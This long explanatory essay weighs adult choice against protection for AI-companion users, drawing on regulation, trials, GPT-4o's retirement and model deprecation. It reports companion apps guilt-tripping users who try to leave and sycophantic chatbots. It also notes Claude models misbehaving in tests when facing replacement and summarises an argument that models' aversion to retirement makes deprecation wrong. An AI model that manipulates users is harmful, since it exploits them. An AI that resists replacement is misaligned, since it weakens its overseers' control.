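董 and 汪 also propose that regulators consider a person's mental state when deciding who needs special protection, instead of relying on a single criterion. A companion service could then stay open to most adults while doing more for those in serious difficulty. But the service would have to judge users' mental health, probably from their most private conversations, and some users would resent that as much as the closure.

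The Measures also give users claims against companies. A provider that ends a service must give advance notice where possible, although Latham & Watkins mentions no minimum period. The provider must also let users copy and delete their conversation histories. That duty was in force throughout Doubao's three-month access period, so a user could reasonably argue that selecting tens of thousands of messages by hand was not a proper way to copy them. Qwen's users were in a worse position, because Alibaba cut off access to their personas' histories five days before the duty took effect.

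### Narrower laws in American states

State laws in the US leave companies more freedom to offer companions to adults. According to Just Security, California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI when a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and have safeguards against sexually explicit material. New York's law, S3008C, focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer.

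Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 take effect on 1 January 2027. They address suicide, self-harm and sexual exploitation, and restrict the use of some manipulative techniques on minors, such as messages in which the chatbot acts as though the user has abandoned it and reward systems that keep a child coming back.

None of these laws includes a general ban on inducing dependence in adults, as China's rules do. A company that meets its duties on disclosure and crises can keep running a companion for adults, so users who dislike a safeguard that goes beyond those duties can still ask the company to remove it. California and New York also enforce their laws mainly after a product is in use, through lawsuits, action by the state attorney general or penalties. Companies therefore don't need prior approval, but they may still withdraw a companion for fear of being sued.

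Just Security argues that the US should regulate emotional dependence directly, for all ages and preferably at the federal level. Such a law could cover adults whom child-safety rules miss. But if it were worded as broadly as China's and did not define dependence, large American companies would have the same reason as ByteDance to remove adult companions from their main products.

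## Adult choice against protection: the arguments and the evidence

China's rule against inducing dependence covers adults who know they are talking to software and want to continue. Luka's filter and OpenAI's safety routing also affected such adults. Whether anyone should overrule their choice depends partly on principle and partly on how AI companions affect their users, which researchers have only recently begun to test in large trials.

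### The case for adult choice

Adults are usually better placed than a company to judge what helps them. A widower who talks to his Replika every evening knows how he spent his evenings before, which friends he still sees and whether he is sleeping, while Luka, Replika's developer, knows only what he types. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the decision would be the widower's even if he judged badly. Arneson quotes Feinberg's reason in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*: a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else".

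*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that several studies suggest AI companions can reduce loneliness and help people feel heard, though others link them to greater loneliness. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chats. A small trial could easily miss addiction in a minority of heavy users, but the result is evidence against calling AI companions addictive in general.

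The studies of grief among Replika and ChatGPT users suggest that removing a companion can also do harm. A company has to weigh that harm against whatever harm the removal prevents. The grief is a better argument against sudden removal than against protection in general, because much of the distress may come from how a company makes the change.

Users also object when companies dismiss them as addicted, because any defence of a companion then counts as another symptom. The label may be accurate for some people, but it needs evidence from their lives, not just their disagreement.

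### The case for protection

Relying on a chatbot can impair the judgement that people use to defend that reliance, and sycophancy is one way this could happen. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people were asked to talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked to choose which to continue with, 54.6% picked the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who preferred the challenging chatbot tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. A user can therefore sincerely prefer a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its advice.

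The worst harms may also fall on people who never join a campaign. Someone who is suicidal or losing touch with reality would struggle to organise a petition for better safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of serious trouble. By February 2026 the service had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, very large numbers of users would have been showing these signs.

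| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The estimates depend on OpenAI's own definitions, and the company warned that they could change materially as its methods improved. They also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are ill. But they suggest that a campaign reveals little about the people most at risk. Wu counted 6,270 accounts posting under #keep4o in eight months, less than half a percent of the 1.35 million people with possible heightened attachment in a single week.

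The attachment figure also supports the argument for adult choice. If it is roughly right, more than 99.8% of weekly users show no sign of this attachment, so a restriction on everyone would mostly affect people who don't need it.

Finally, companies can profit from attachment. The review on hyper-attachment describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye. Their characters appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out, or described physically holding the user back, and these tactics increased engagement. If an app keeps people talking by making them feel guilty about leaving, the time they spend there is poor evidence that they freely chose to stay. But this is mainly a reason to ban the manipulation, and a much weaker reason to take away a companion that doesn't use it.

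### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because the person acting believes it will do them good. The word "only" excludes several of the disputed changes. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 mostly for product reasons, so the withdrawal was at most partly paternalistic, even if it felt high-handed.

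It is also debatable whether a company interferes with anyone's liberty when it stops offering a service. The encyclopedia discusses a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say that the father restricted the child's liberty. A ChatGPT subscriber has a similarly weak claim to one particular model. The claim is stronger if the company advertised the feature or promised to keep it, as Luka and OpenAI did.

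Philosophers distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from the 19th-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and nobody nearby speaks his language well enough to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he knew and still wanted to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then.

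Few real choices are either fully informed or completely confused, so Feinberg asked whether a choice was "voluntary enough". According to Arneson, Feinberg thought several things could make a choice less voluntary, including pressure from others, a factual mistake, faulty reasoning, haste, and an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking. The more severe and irreversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be. By this standard, the bar is very low for somebody who wants to spend an evening flirting with a chatbot, but extremely high for somebody who wants its help with a suicide plan, and very few people in acute distress would meet it.

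Feinberg wrote mainly about criminal law, where the state can imprison people who disobey. A company has less power over its users, so it may need less justification for interfering. But its users cannot vote it out, and it has its own financial interests.

Arneson thinks Feinberg was wrong to reject hard paternalism altogether. Seat belt laws and a religious government that dictates how everyone lives both override people's choices, but to very different degrees. If an interference is slight and the person stands to lose an enormous amount without it, Arneson calls an absolute refusal to interfere "fanaticism". On his view, OpenAI could be right to switch models for one message against a competent user's wishes if this had a real chance of saving a life. Ending a years-long relationship would need much stronger evidence of benefit.

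Overriding someone's voluntary choice for their own good is still hard paternalism if they are later grateful for it. Arneson illustrates this part of Feinberg's position with young people who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, knowing that older smokers often regret it. Their later regret would not make the original choice involuntary. Likewise, if a Replika user is glad a year later that Luka imposed its filter, that is some evidence that the change helped, but not that it respected her choice at the time.

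Most of the disputed safeguards combine the two kinds, because they treat users in different circumstances alike.

| Safeguard | Soft paternalism, or none | Hard paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's filter | Blocking sexual messages that the user doesn't want | Blocking roleplay that an informed adult wants |
| GPT-4o's final retirement, so far as it was protective | Protecting people whose delusions the model might reinforce | Ending an attachment that a competent adult has chosen |
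| Safety routing | Switching models briefly for someone in acute distress | Switching models over ordinary affection, with no opt-out |
| Break reminders | Suggesting a pause that the user can ignore | None |
| Age sorting | Restricting minors, or asking an adult for proof of age | Refusing erotica to a verified adult for their own good |
| China's rule on dependence | Stopping companies from manipulating users | Limiting a companion that a competent adult understands and wants |

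Blocking unwanted sexual messages is not paternalism, since users had asked Luka to do it. Break reminders are closer to what the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call a *nudge*, which steers people without taking away any option.

An age check for an adult works rather like the bridge example. ChatGPT restricts the user, confirms their age and then lifts the restriction. Safety routing lacks that last step, so a wrongly flagged user cannot show that they are fine and get their chosen model back for that reply.

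Retiring a model is harder to defend as help for the individual user, because it affects everyone in order to protect some. The encyclopedia calls this *impure paternalism*: more people lose freedom than receive protection. For a user who was doing well with GPT-4o, the honest justification is that the model was dangerous for other people and OpenAI could not separate the two groups. That might still be a good reason, but it is different from telling her that losing the model is for her own good.

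### Value, dependence and the meaning of protest

The strength of campaigners' protest does not prove that a companion was valuable, as they often claim, or that users were dependent on it, as critics claim.

Two hypothetical subscribers, Maya and Tom, each write that they can't cope without GPT-4o. Maya used it for 20 minutes most evenings to rehearse difficult conversations with her sister, and the sisters are now speaking again. Tom used it for six hours a night and has stopped answering his friends' messages. Their posts could be identical. Both may be grieving, both paid $20 a month, and both might sign a petition. A reader would need to know about the rest of their lives to tell them apart.

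A protest provides evidence of harmful dependence only if dependent people are more likely to protest than others. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 GPT-4o users are harmfully dependent, that 40% of those 100 protest, and that 10% of the other 900 do. There will be 40 dependent protesters and 90 others, so the share with harmful dependence is

40 ÷ (40 + 90) = 31%.

In this invented example, learning that someone has protested raises the chance that they are dependent from 10% to 31%, so most protesters still aren't dependent. If harmful dependence instead makes people withdraw, and only 5% of the dependent group protest, then 5 of 95 protesters are dependent, or about 5%. That is below the original 10%, so protest would be evidence against dependence. Nobody knows the real numbers. The intensity of a protest doesn't settle the question either, because people also protest harder when they have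 lost something very good for them or when a company's staff have mocked them.

A person can depend completely on something, such as a hearing aid, and be much better off for it. OpenAI's definition of the problem allows for this, since it refers to signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The dispute is therefore about whether relying on an AI companion damages the rest of someone's life, and other kinds of evidence could help settle that.

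| Evidence | Suggests a valuable companion | Suggests harmful dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment over several months | Holds up as attachment grows | Falls while the wish to continue grows |
| Friends, sleep and work | Hold up or improve | Suffer as use increases |
| Attempts to cut down | Succeed without much trouble | Fail repeatedly |
| Months after losing it | The person is still worse off than before | The person recovers and does better than before |

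Grief in the first week after a loss fits both explanations, but they predict different outcomes once the grief fades. A company planning to retire a model could survey a random sample of its users before the announcement and for six months afterwards. The sample would include people who never post about it, whom studies of hashtags miss. Researchers would also need a comparison group, since people's lives change for many reasons in six months.

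### Trials of chatbot use

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of enjoyment and attachment. It distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure people get from something, from *wanting*, the desire to continue it. In addiction, people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The researchers adjusted one language model's internal activity so that it acted more or less eager to form a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for four weeks, with a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday.

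At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the 20th session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People who had the warmer versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. Attachment was strongest with moderately warm versions, since the warmest put some people off. After four weeks, the warmer versions had made no discernible difference to emotional health, loneliness or social connection.

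About 23% of participants wanted their chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency forming. Much of this had nothing to do with warmth. They calculate that there would be one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one. With their reported odds ratio, that implies rates of about 25% in the warm group and 21% in the cold group. The effect was larger when a warm chatbot also discussed personal topics, with one extra case for every 11 people. The pattern may also partly reflect sadness that a month-long study was ending. The trial gives reasonable evidence that warmth can increase attachment without improving wellbeing, but it doesn't show that a quarter of users are becoming addicted.

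Earlier, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial with GPT-4o itself. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

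But participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The random assignments gave mixed results. After adjusting for time spent, people assigned to discuss personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the whole study, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not say whether ChatGPT was responsible. Participants also averaged only about five minutes of use a day, far less than the people in the most painful cases.

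Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy over a longer period. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. Those with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. Still, it supports the worry that a chatbot can feel helpful while making friends and family seem slightly disappointing by comparison.

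People who choose companion apps may react differently from volunteers in a trial. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were still heavily involved with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The link was weak, and nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out before the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw and chat more. Companion users often start out lonely. The review on hyper-attachment cites a study in which 90% of students using chatbots were lonely, a much higher share than in comparable student groups.

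Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of taking AI away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026. They used a browser extension to block AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for 14 days in one group and one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect, and led people to see others in person more often. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the comparison group. Their general emotional state did not change significantly.

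The trial is better evidence that ordinary use of AI can crowd out small contacts with other people than that OpenAI helped GPT-4o's users by taking it away. Participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. They agreed to stop for $40 a week and knew they would get AI back. Anyone who would refuse to give up a companion for that amount could not take part, so the trial excluded many of the people whose response would matter most to this dispute.

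The trials show small average effects in people who mostly weren't attached to a companion. They give companies good reason to study a model's warmth and flattery before releasing it, but little reason to take a companion away from all users. They also don't rule out severe harm to a few people, which could easily be missed in an average over a thousand volunteers.

### OpenAI's measurements of its replies

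OpenAI's October 2025 figures are narrower and cover how ChatGPT responds once someone is in trouble. The company had already said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5, launched that August, cut poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. It then worked with more than 170 clinicians on an update, which it released on 3 October.

Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new model gave 39% fewer undesirable replies when users showed signs of psychosis or mania, 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer when users showed emotional reliance. This comparison is the most useful one for the GPT-4o dispute because it includes the model that users wanted back. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so some replies were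 hard to judge.

OpenAI also compared the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5. It estimated that, in real use, replies falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, on new tests graded by AI models, the share of acceptable replies rose from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance and from 27.3% to 92.6% for delusions, psychosis and mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which helps to explain the low starting scores. The scores therefore do not measure how often ChatGPT failed mentally ill users in practice.

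The earlier version dates from 15 August, when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. It gave acceptable replies in only about half of the hard cases on emotional reliance. OpenAI published no score for the colder version of 7 August, so it isn't clear whether the extra warmth made any difference. Even so, a company that changes a model's personality after a protest would be wise to run such a test before releasing the new version.

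All these figures measure whether ChatGPT follows OpenAI's policy, not whether its users' lives improve. In one of the company's examples, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there to add to the good things people give them, and asks what makes talking to it easier. This reply would count as a success whether the user was lonely and found it helpful, or had thought carefully about the matter and found it patronising.

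### Did newer models lose GPT-4o's empathy?

Many #keep4o supporters said that newer models were colder. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by giving GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini the same scripted messages in 14 emotional scenarios. These ranged from panic attacks to a teenager looking for an AI friend. Each model went through every scenario five times and gave ten replies each time, for a total of 2,100. An automated system scored them from 1 to 10.

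| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better at spotting a crisis but more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. GPT-4o had a serious weakness that the averages don't show. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm began to describe their distress, GPT-4o's score for recognising a crisis fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

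Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, and that users remembered its best moments and never noticed the crises it missed. That may be partly right, but o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and o4-mini never attracted a comparable following. Keeman and Keeman reply that far fewer people talked to o4-mini in ChatGPT.

The study doesn't show that users imagined the change. The scoring system belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had checked its scores against those of human experts. The researchers also tested GPT-5-mini, a small model, through the API, whereas subscribers had complained about the full GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Most importantly, two replies that feel different may get the same score on a clinical rubric for empathy. OpenAI evidently thought tone mattered, since it kept adjusting it. The study is better evidence about safety than about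 tone. Users may have been right that GPT-4o was better company without knowing that it was worse at detecting danger.

### How companies state the balance

OpenAI stated its view most plainly in September 2025, when Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that these three aims conflict and that OpenAI puts safety first for teenagers. If a teenager is having suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact their parents and, if it cannot reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. For adults, it emphasizes freedom. ChatGPT should not explain how to commit suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide.

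Altman wanted to extend adults' freedom as far as possible "without causing harm or undermining anyone else's freedom", which leaves open the hardest case, whether "harm" includes harm to the user. If it means only harm to other people, this is close to Feinberg's position, and OpenAI should let an informed adult have a companion that may be bad for them. If it includes harm to the user, OpenAI can restrict almost anything it considers unhealthy. Users discovered the broad version of safety routing later that month, which suggests that OpenAI was using the second meaning while many users had understood the first.

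In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to designing for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. That rules out the guilt-inducing messages that companion apps send when users say goodbye. But someone still has to decide when time on the service is beneficial, and a user who spends every evening with ChatGPT may disagree with OpenAI.

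An October 2026 revision organised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency and care. It says models should serve what people value and should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest signal of it. This creates a strong presumption in favour of adults' stated wishes. The word "ordinarily" leaves room to override those wishes, and Feinberg's standard would be one way to decide when to do so, with more caution about following them as the possible harm becomes graver and harder to reverse.

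The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 uses a different test. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude may give emotional support to someone who depends on it, while showing that it cares about the person having other support too, and it should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The test works well for Maya and Tom, since Maya would probably approve of her evenings with GPT-4o and Tom might not approve of his. Its weakness is that a company may wrongly assume users would endorse what the company prefers. Asking users when they are calm and have nothing to lose by answering honestly would be more reliable.

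## Notice, continued access, export and consent given in advance

A company can ask people about a change only if it tells them before the change is made. In the main cases so far, companies gave anywhere from no warning to just under four weeks.

| Change | Notice | What users kept |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's filter, February 2023 | None | The old version, restored to existing users after about seven weeks |
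| GPT-4o's first withdrawal, August 2025 | None | The model itself, restored to subscribers within days |
| End of open-ended chat for teenagers on Character.AI, November 2025 | 27 days, with a falling time limit | Old chats, to read but not continue |
| GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Old chats, continued by newer models |
| Qwen's personas, July 2026 | 6 days for companions and user-made personas, 11 for other agents | Only what they had saved themselves |
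| Doubao's personas, July 2026 | 12 days | Old chats, to read for three months |

Notice gives people time to save what they want, finish a piece of work, try a replacement and say goodbye. It is also the cheapest remedy, since the company only has to keep running something that already works. It addresses the complaint about suddenness, which, according to Platformer, made the loss of GPT-4o hurt more.

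GPT-5 and GPT-4o left ChatGPT on the same day, but OpenAI gave GPT-5's users three months' notice and GPT-4o's users 15 days. It had announced GPT-5's retirement in November, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). When the models were removed, GPT-5 was about six months old and GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, by Wu's count. If notice is meant to help people adjust, GPT-4o's users should have had the longer period, because more people loved that model and it had been available for longer.

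Notice doesn't help people who don't see it, such as the Doubao user who was arranging a funeral. An email would reach more people than a message inside the app. Long notice is also unsuitable when the danger is urgent, because a model that misses signs of crisis would keep missing them for two more months. Even long notice doesn't help someone who has no acceptable alternative to move to.

### Legacy access and fixed versions

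Legacy access helps people who think the replacement isn't good enough or need more time to judge it. OpenAI still offers legacy access to organisations, but its help page is confusing because it lists GPT-4o as available below a paragraph stating that OpenAI has retired the model.

The main cost of legacy access is computing. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models. Part of that cost is fixed, because the company needs chips to keep a model ready and staff to test it however few people use it. If the fixed part were $300,000 a month, it would come to $3 per user with 100,000 users, but $60 with 5,000, three times the price of a Plus subscription. Legacy access therefore gets harder to justify as casual users leave, even if the people who remain care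 more.

Readers of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, questioned how much of an obstacle this is. One pointed out that OpenAI offered developers about a hundred models. Another suggested restarting old models perhaps once a month, which would need very little computing power. That proposal was meant to benefit the models. It could also suit a user who wants an occasional conversation with an old companion, but it would do little for someone who talks to one every night.

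Keeping an old model available also preserves its faults. In Keeman and Keeman's tests, GPT-4o was worse than GPT-5-mini at recognising a crisis, so the people most attached to the old model would keep the weaker protection. A company can add safeguards around an old model instead of changing it. OpenAI did this with safety routing, but users complained that they no longer had the model they had chosen.

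Developers, unlike ChatGPT's subscribers, can choose a fixed version of a model by putting a dated name such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101" in their software. The software then uses that version until the company retires it, which addresses the complaint that a companion changed overnight. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises developers at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired, and an email to customers still using it through Anthropic's own API. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days' notice, but every retirement that Anthropic announced from December 2025 to November 2026 had 60 to 62.

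A fixed version preserves only the model. The app's system prompt, filters and memory can still change, and a person who moves to the API has to replace them, usually with some programming. The version a user wants may also never have been fixed. In March 2025 OpenAI planned to turn its latest improvements to GPT-4o into a fixed, dated version, but Wu found it had never done so. The newest fixed GPT-4o dated from November 2024, months before the version many campaigners had grown used to.

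### Export of chats and personas

A user can copy a companion's persona description, saved memories and chat history as text, which another service can in principle read, but can't copy the model, which supplies much of the character. Maya, the invented subscriber who rehearsed conversations with her sister, might have told ChatGPT to tease her but take her side when she was upset. Another model could follow the same instruction and tease her too sharply, or take her side when GPT-4o would have asked what her sister had meant.

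ChatGPT's model changes provide a rough test of whether a transcript is enough to preserve a companion. Both times OpenAI removed GPT-4o, newer models continued users' old conversations, and after the final retirement OpenAI also moved custom GPTs to the closest current models. Users kept their accounts and full chat histories, but many felt that someone else was answering. Some people do rebuild a companion to their own satisfaction with a new model, but a transcript clearly isn't enough for everyone.

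Export is still worth having because it preserves a record of something that mattered and makes leaving easier. According to research Wu cites, people who can't take their data with them have less bargaining power when a service changes. A company that knows its users can leave has more reason to treat them well, even if few leave.

A useful export tool would produce one file containing the whole history, the companion's description and its memories, whereas Doubao's users had to select messages by hand. Users should also get the file well before the closing date, so that they can run the old and new companions side by side and adjust the new one's instructions. Building the tool would take some engineering, and exporting creates a privacy risk for users, since a file of intimate messages may end up on a shared laptop or with a less careful company. A further difficulty is that the person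 who loves a character may not be the person who wrote it.

### Releasing the weights

Some #keep4o supporters asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights. This would give users the model itself, which an export leaves out, and would also let competitors study it.

Users might find the result less familiar than they hoped, because the weights don't include ChatGPT's memory feature or system prompt. A model like GPT-4o would probably also need more hardware than most people own, so many would have to rely on another company to run it, and that company could close too.

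The more serious objection is that the model could be run without its safeguards. Age checks, safety routing and human review run outside the weights, so whoever hosted a copy could leave them out. Anyone with the skill could also retrain the model to weaken its refusals.

### Anthropic's retirement commitments

Anthropic has chosen to preserve model weights without publishing them. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of future models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. This costs little because storing a model is much cheaper than running it. Keeping the weights gives users nothing immediately, but it would let Anthropic bring a model back if it changed its mind or if running old models became cheaper.

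The loss to users who value a particular model was only one of Anthropic's four reasons. Anthropic also wanted researchers to be able to study old models. It worried about safety because some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement and had no other way to prevent it. The fourth reason, which it called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

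Anthropic interviews each model when retiring it. Staff ask about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and keep the transcript with the model's weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on these preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a trial support page for people switching models.

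Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users can still choose the model in the Claude app and that developers can request access. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because, in its interview, it had expressed a wish to share its "musings and reflections". Opus 3 was popular with users and staff, and Anthropic described it as its most aligned model at the time of its release, so keeping it involved less conflict between users' attachment and safety than keeping GPT-4o would have. Anthropic made no such promise for other models and has since retired seven more for developers.

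Some critics think that retiring a model wrongs the model itself. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of the research group Anima Labs that many models, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to their own retirement, and that retiring them is therefore disrespectful. Newer models show less aversion, but Starlight suspects that they have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with the company. Starlight calls the essay unfinished, and the group's founders did not review it before publication.

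The argument has a weakness that GPT-4o's users would recognise. If a model objects, it is being wronged, and if it doesn't, it may have been damaged, so either answer counts against the company. What such statements reveal is also unclear, since Anthropic itself warns that an interview's setting can bias a model's responses. The group's founders made a more cautious case earlier in *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), which argues against taking wholly or partly irreversible steps while so much is uncertain. Preserving the weights addresses part of that argument, though it doesn't keep the model running.

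### Instructions given while well

Continued access and export don't help with safeguards that act during a crisis, such as safety routing. For these safeguards, a company could ask users for consent in advance. Medicine does this with *psychiatric advance directives*, in which people record, while well, which treatments they would accept or refuse in a later crisis. Many also name someone to speak for them. Some want the document to bind them even if they object at the time, an arrangement known as a *Ulysses contract*.

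A chatbot user could leave similar instructions. One might ask for a more cautious model at the first sign of mania, while another might ask to keep the same familiar voice and have someone phone their brother. This could satisfy users who resent a company guessing what they need, because they would be the ones deciding. By Feinberg's standard, a choice made calmly and with time to think is also more voluntary than one made in acute distress.

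OpenAI offers a limited form of consent given in advance. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in, without giving details of the chat.

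The human review should prevent many false alarms, which safety routing doesn't do. But Trusted Contact covers only self-harm and lets users choose only whom to alert. They can't say which model should answer them or what should happen if they show signs of mania. OpenAI still reroutes messages whether or not the user has agreed.

Consent given in advance is hardest to apply when the user later changes their mind. Elena, another invented user, nominates her sister as her contact in March. One night in June she removes her sister in the settings and then writes that she wants to die. OpenAI lets users remove a contact at any time, so her sister would hear nothing. Elena may have removed her sister because of the crisis the arrangement was meant for, or because her sister had begun to threaten her, and the software can't easily distinguish the two cases.

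| When removal takes effect | If Elena is hiding a crisis | If her sister has become a threat |
|---|---|---|
| At once (OpenAI's rule) | Her sister hears nothing | Elena is safe from an unwanted alert |
| After 72 hours | Her sister can still help that night | Her sister could receive an alert for three more days |
| On a date agreed in March | Her sister can still help | Elena may be stuck for months |

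A short delay seems best if Elena chose it herself in March and a human reviewer can waive it when she reports a threat. OpenAI's rule also has a good defence, since fewer people would sign up for something they couldn't leave, but it should at least let users opt for the delay. Swapping contacts also leaves the user without one until the new contact accepts the invitation, which may take days. Keeping the old contact until then would close this gap, except where the old contact is the problem.

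Advance instructions may work better for ordinary overuse, where a mistake does less harm. Tom, who talked to GPT-4o for six hours a night, could set a one-hour limit that he could raise only after waiting until the next morning. The Character.AI teenager who had tried to quit and failed might have welcomed a limit like this.

Advance consent won't cover everyone, because some of the people at greatest risk will never fill in the form. The company also still has to detect whether a crisis has begun, and it will sometimes get this wrong. Someone who agreed to be moved to a different model during acute distress has not agreed to be moved whenever they are affectionate. A general clause in the terms of service doesn't count as consent either, because few people read it as a decision about a crisis of their own.

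### What happens to the chats when a company ends

All of these arrangements depend on the company continuing to exist. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company continue operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets, which in this case included users' conversations.

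Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the lead bidder one day after that company was formed. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract they signed on 16 November, which required a court order allowing the chats to move without anyone's further consent. Character.AI's promises in the contract about privacy, consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no promises about its conduct afterwards.

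On 23 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the proposed terms of sale and the lead bidder. They argued that any sale must leave out children's chats and other sensitive data. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats included sexual conversations and talks about suicide with characters posing as therapists. Under the proposed terms, the buyer could resell the data and would not have to honour requests to delete it, although Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information for money.

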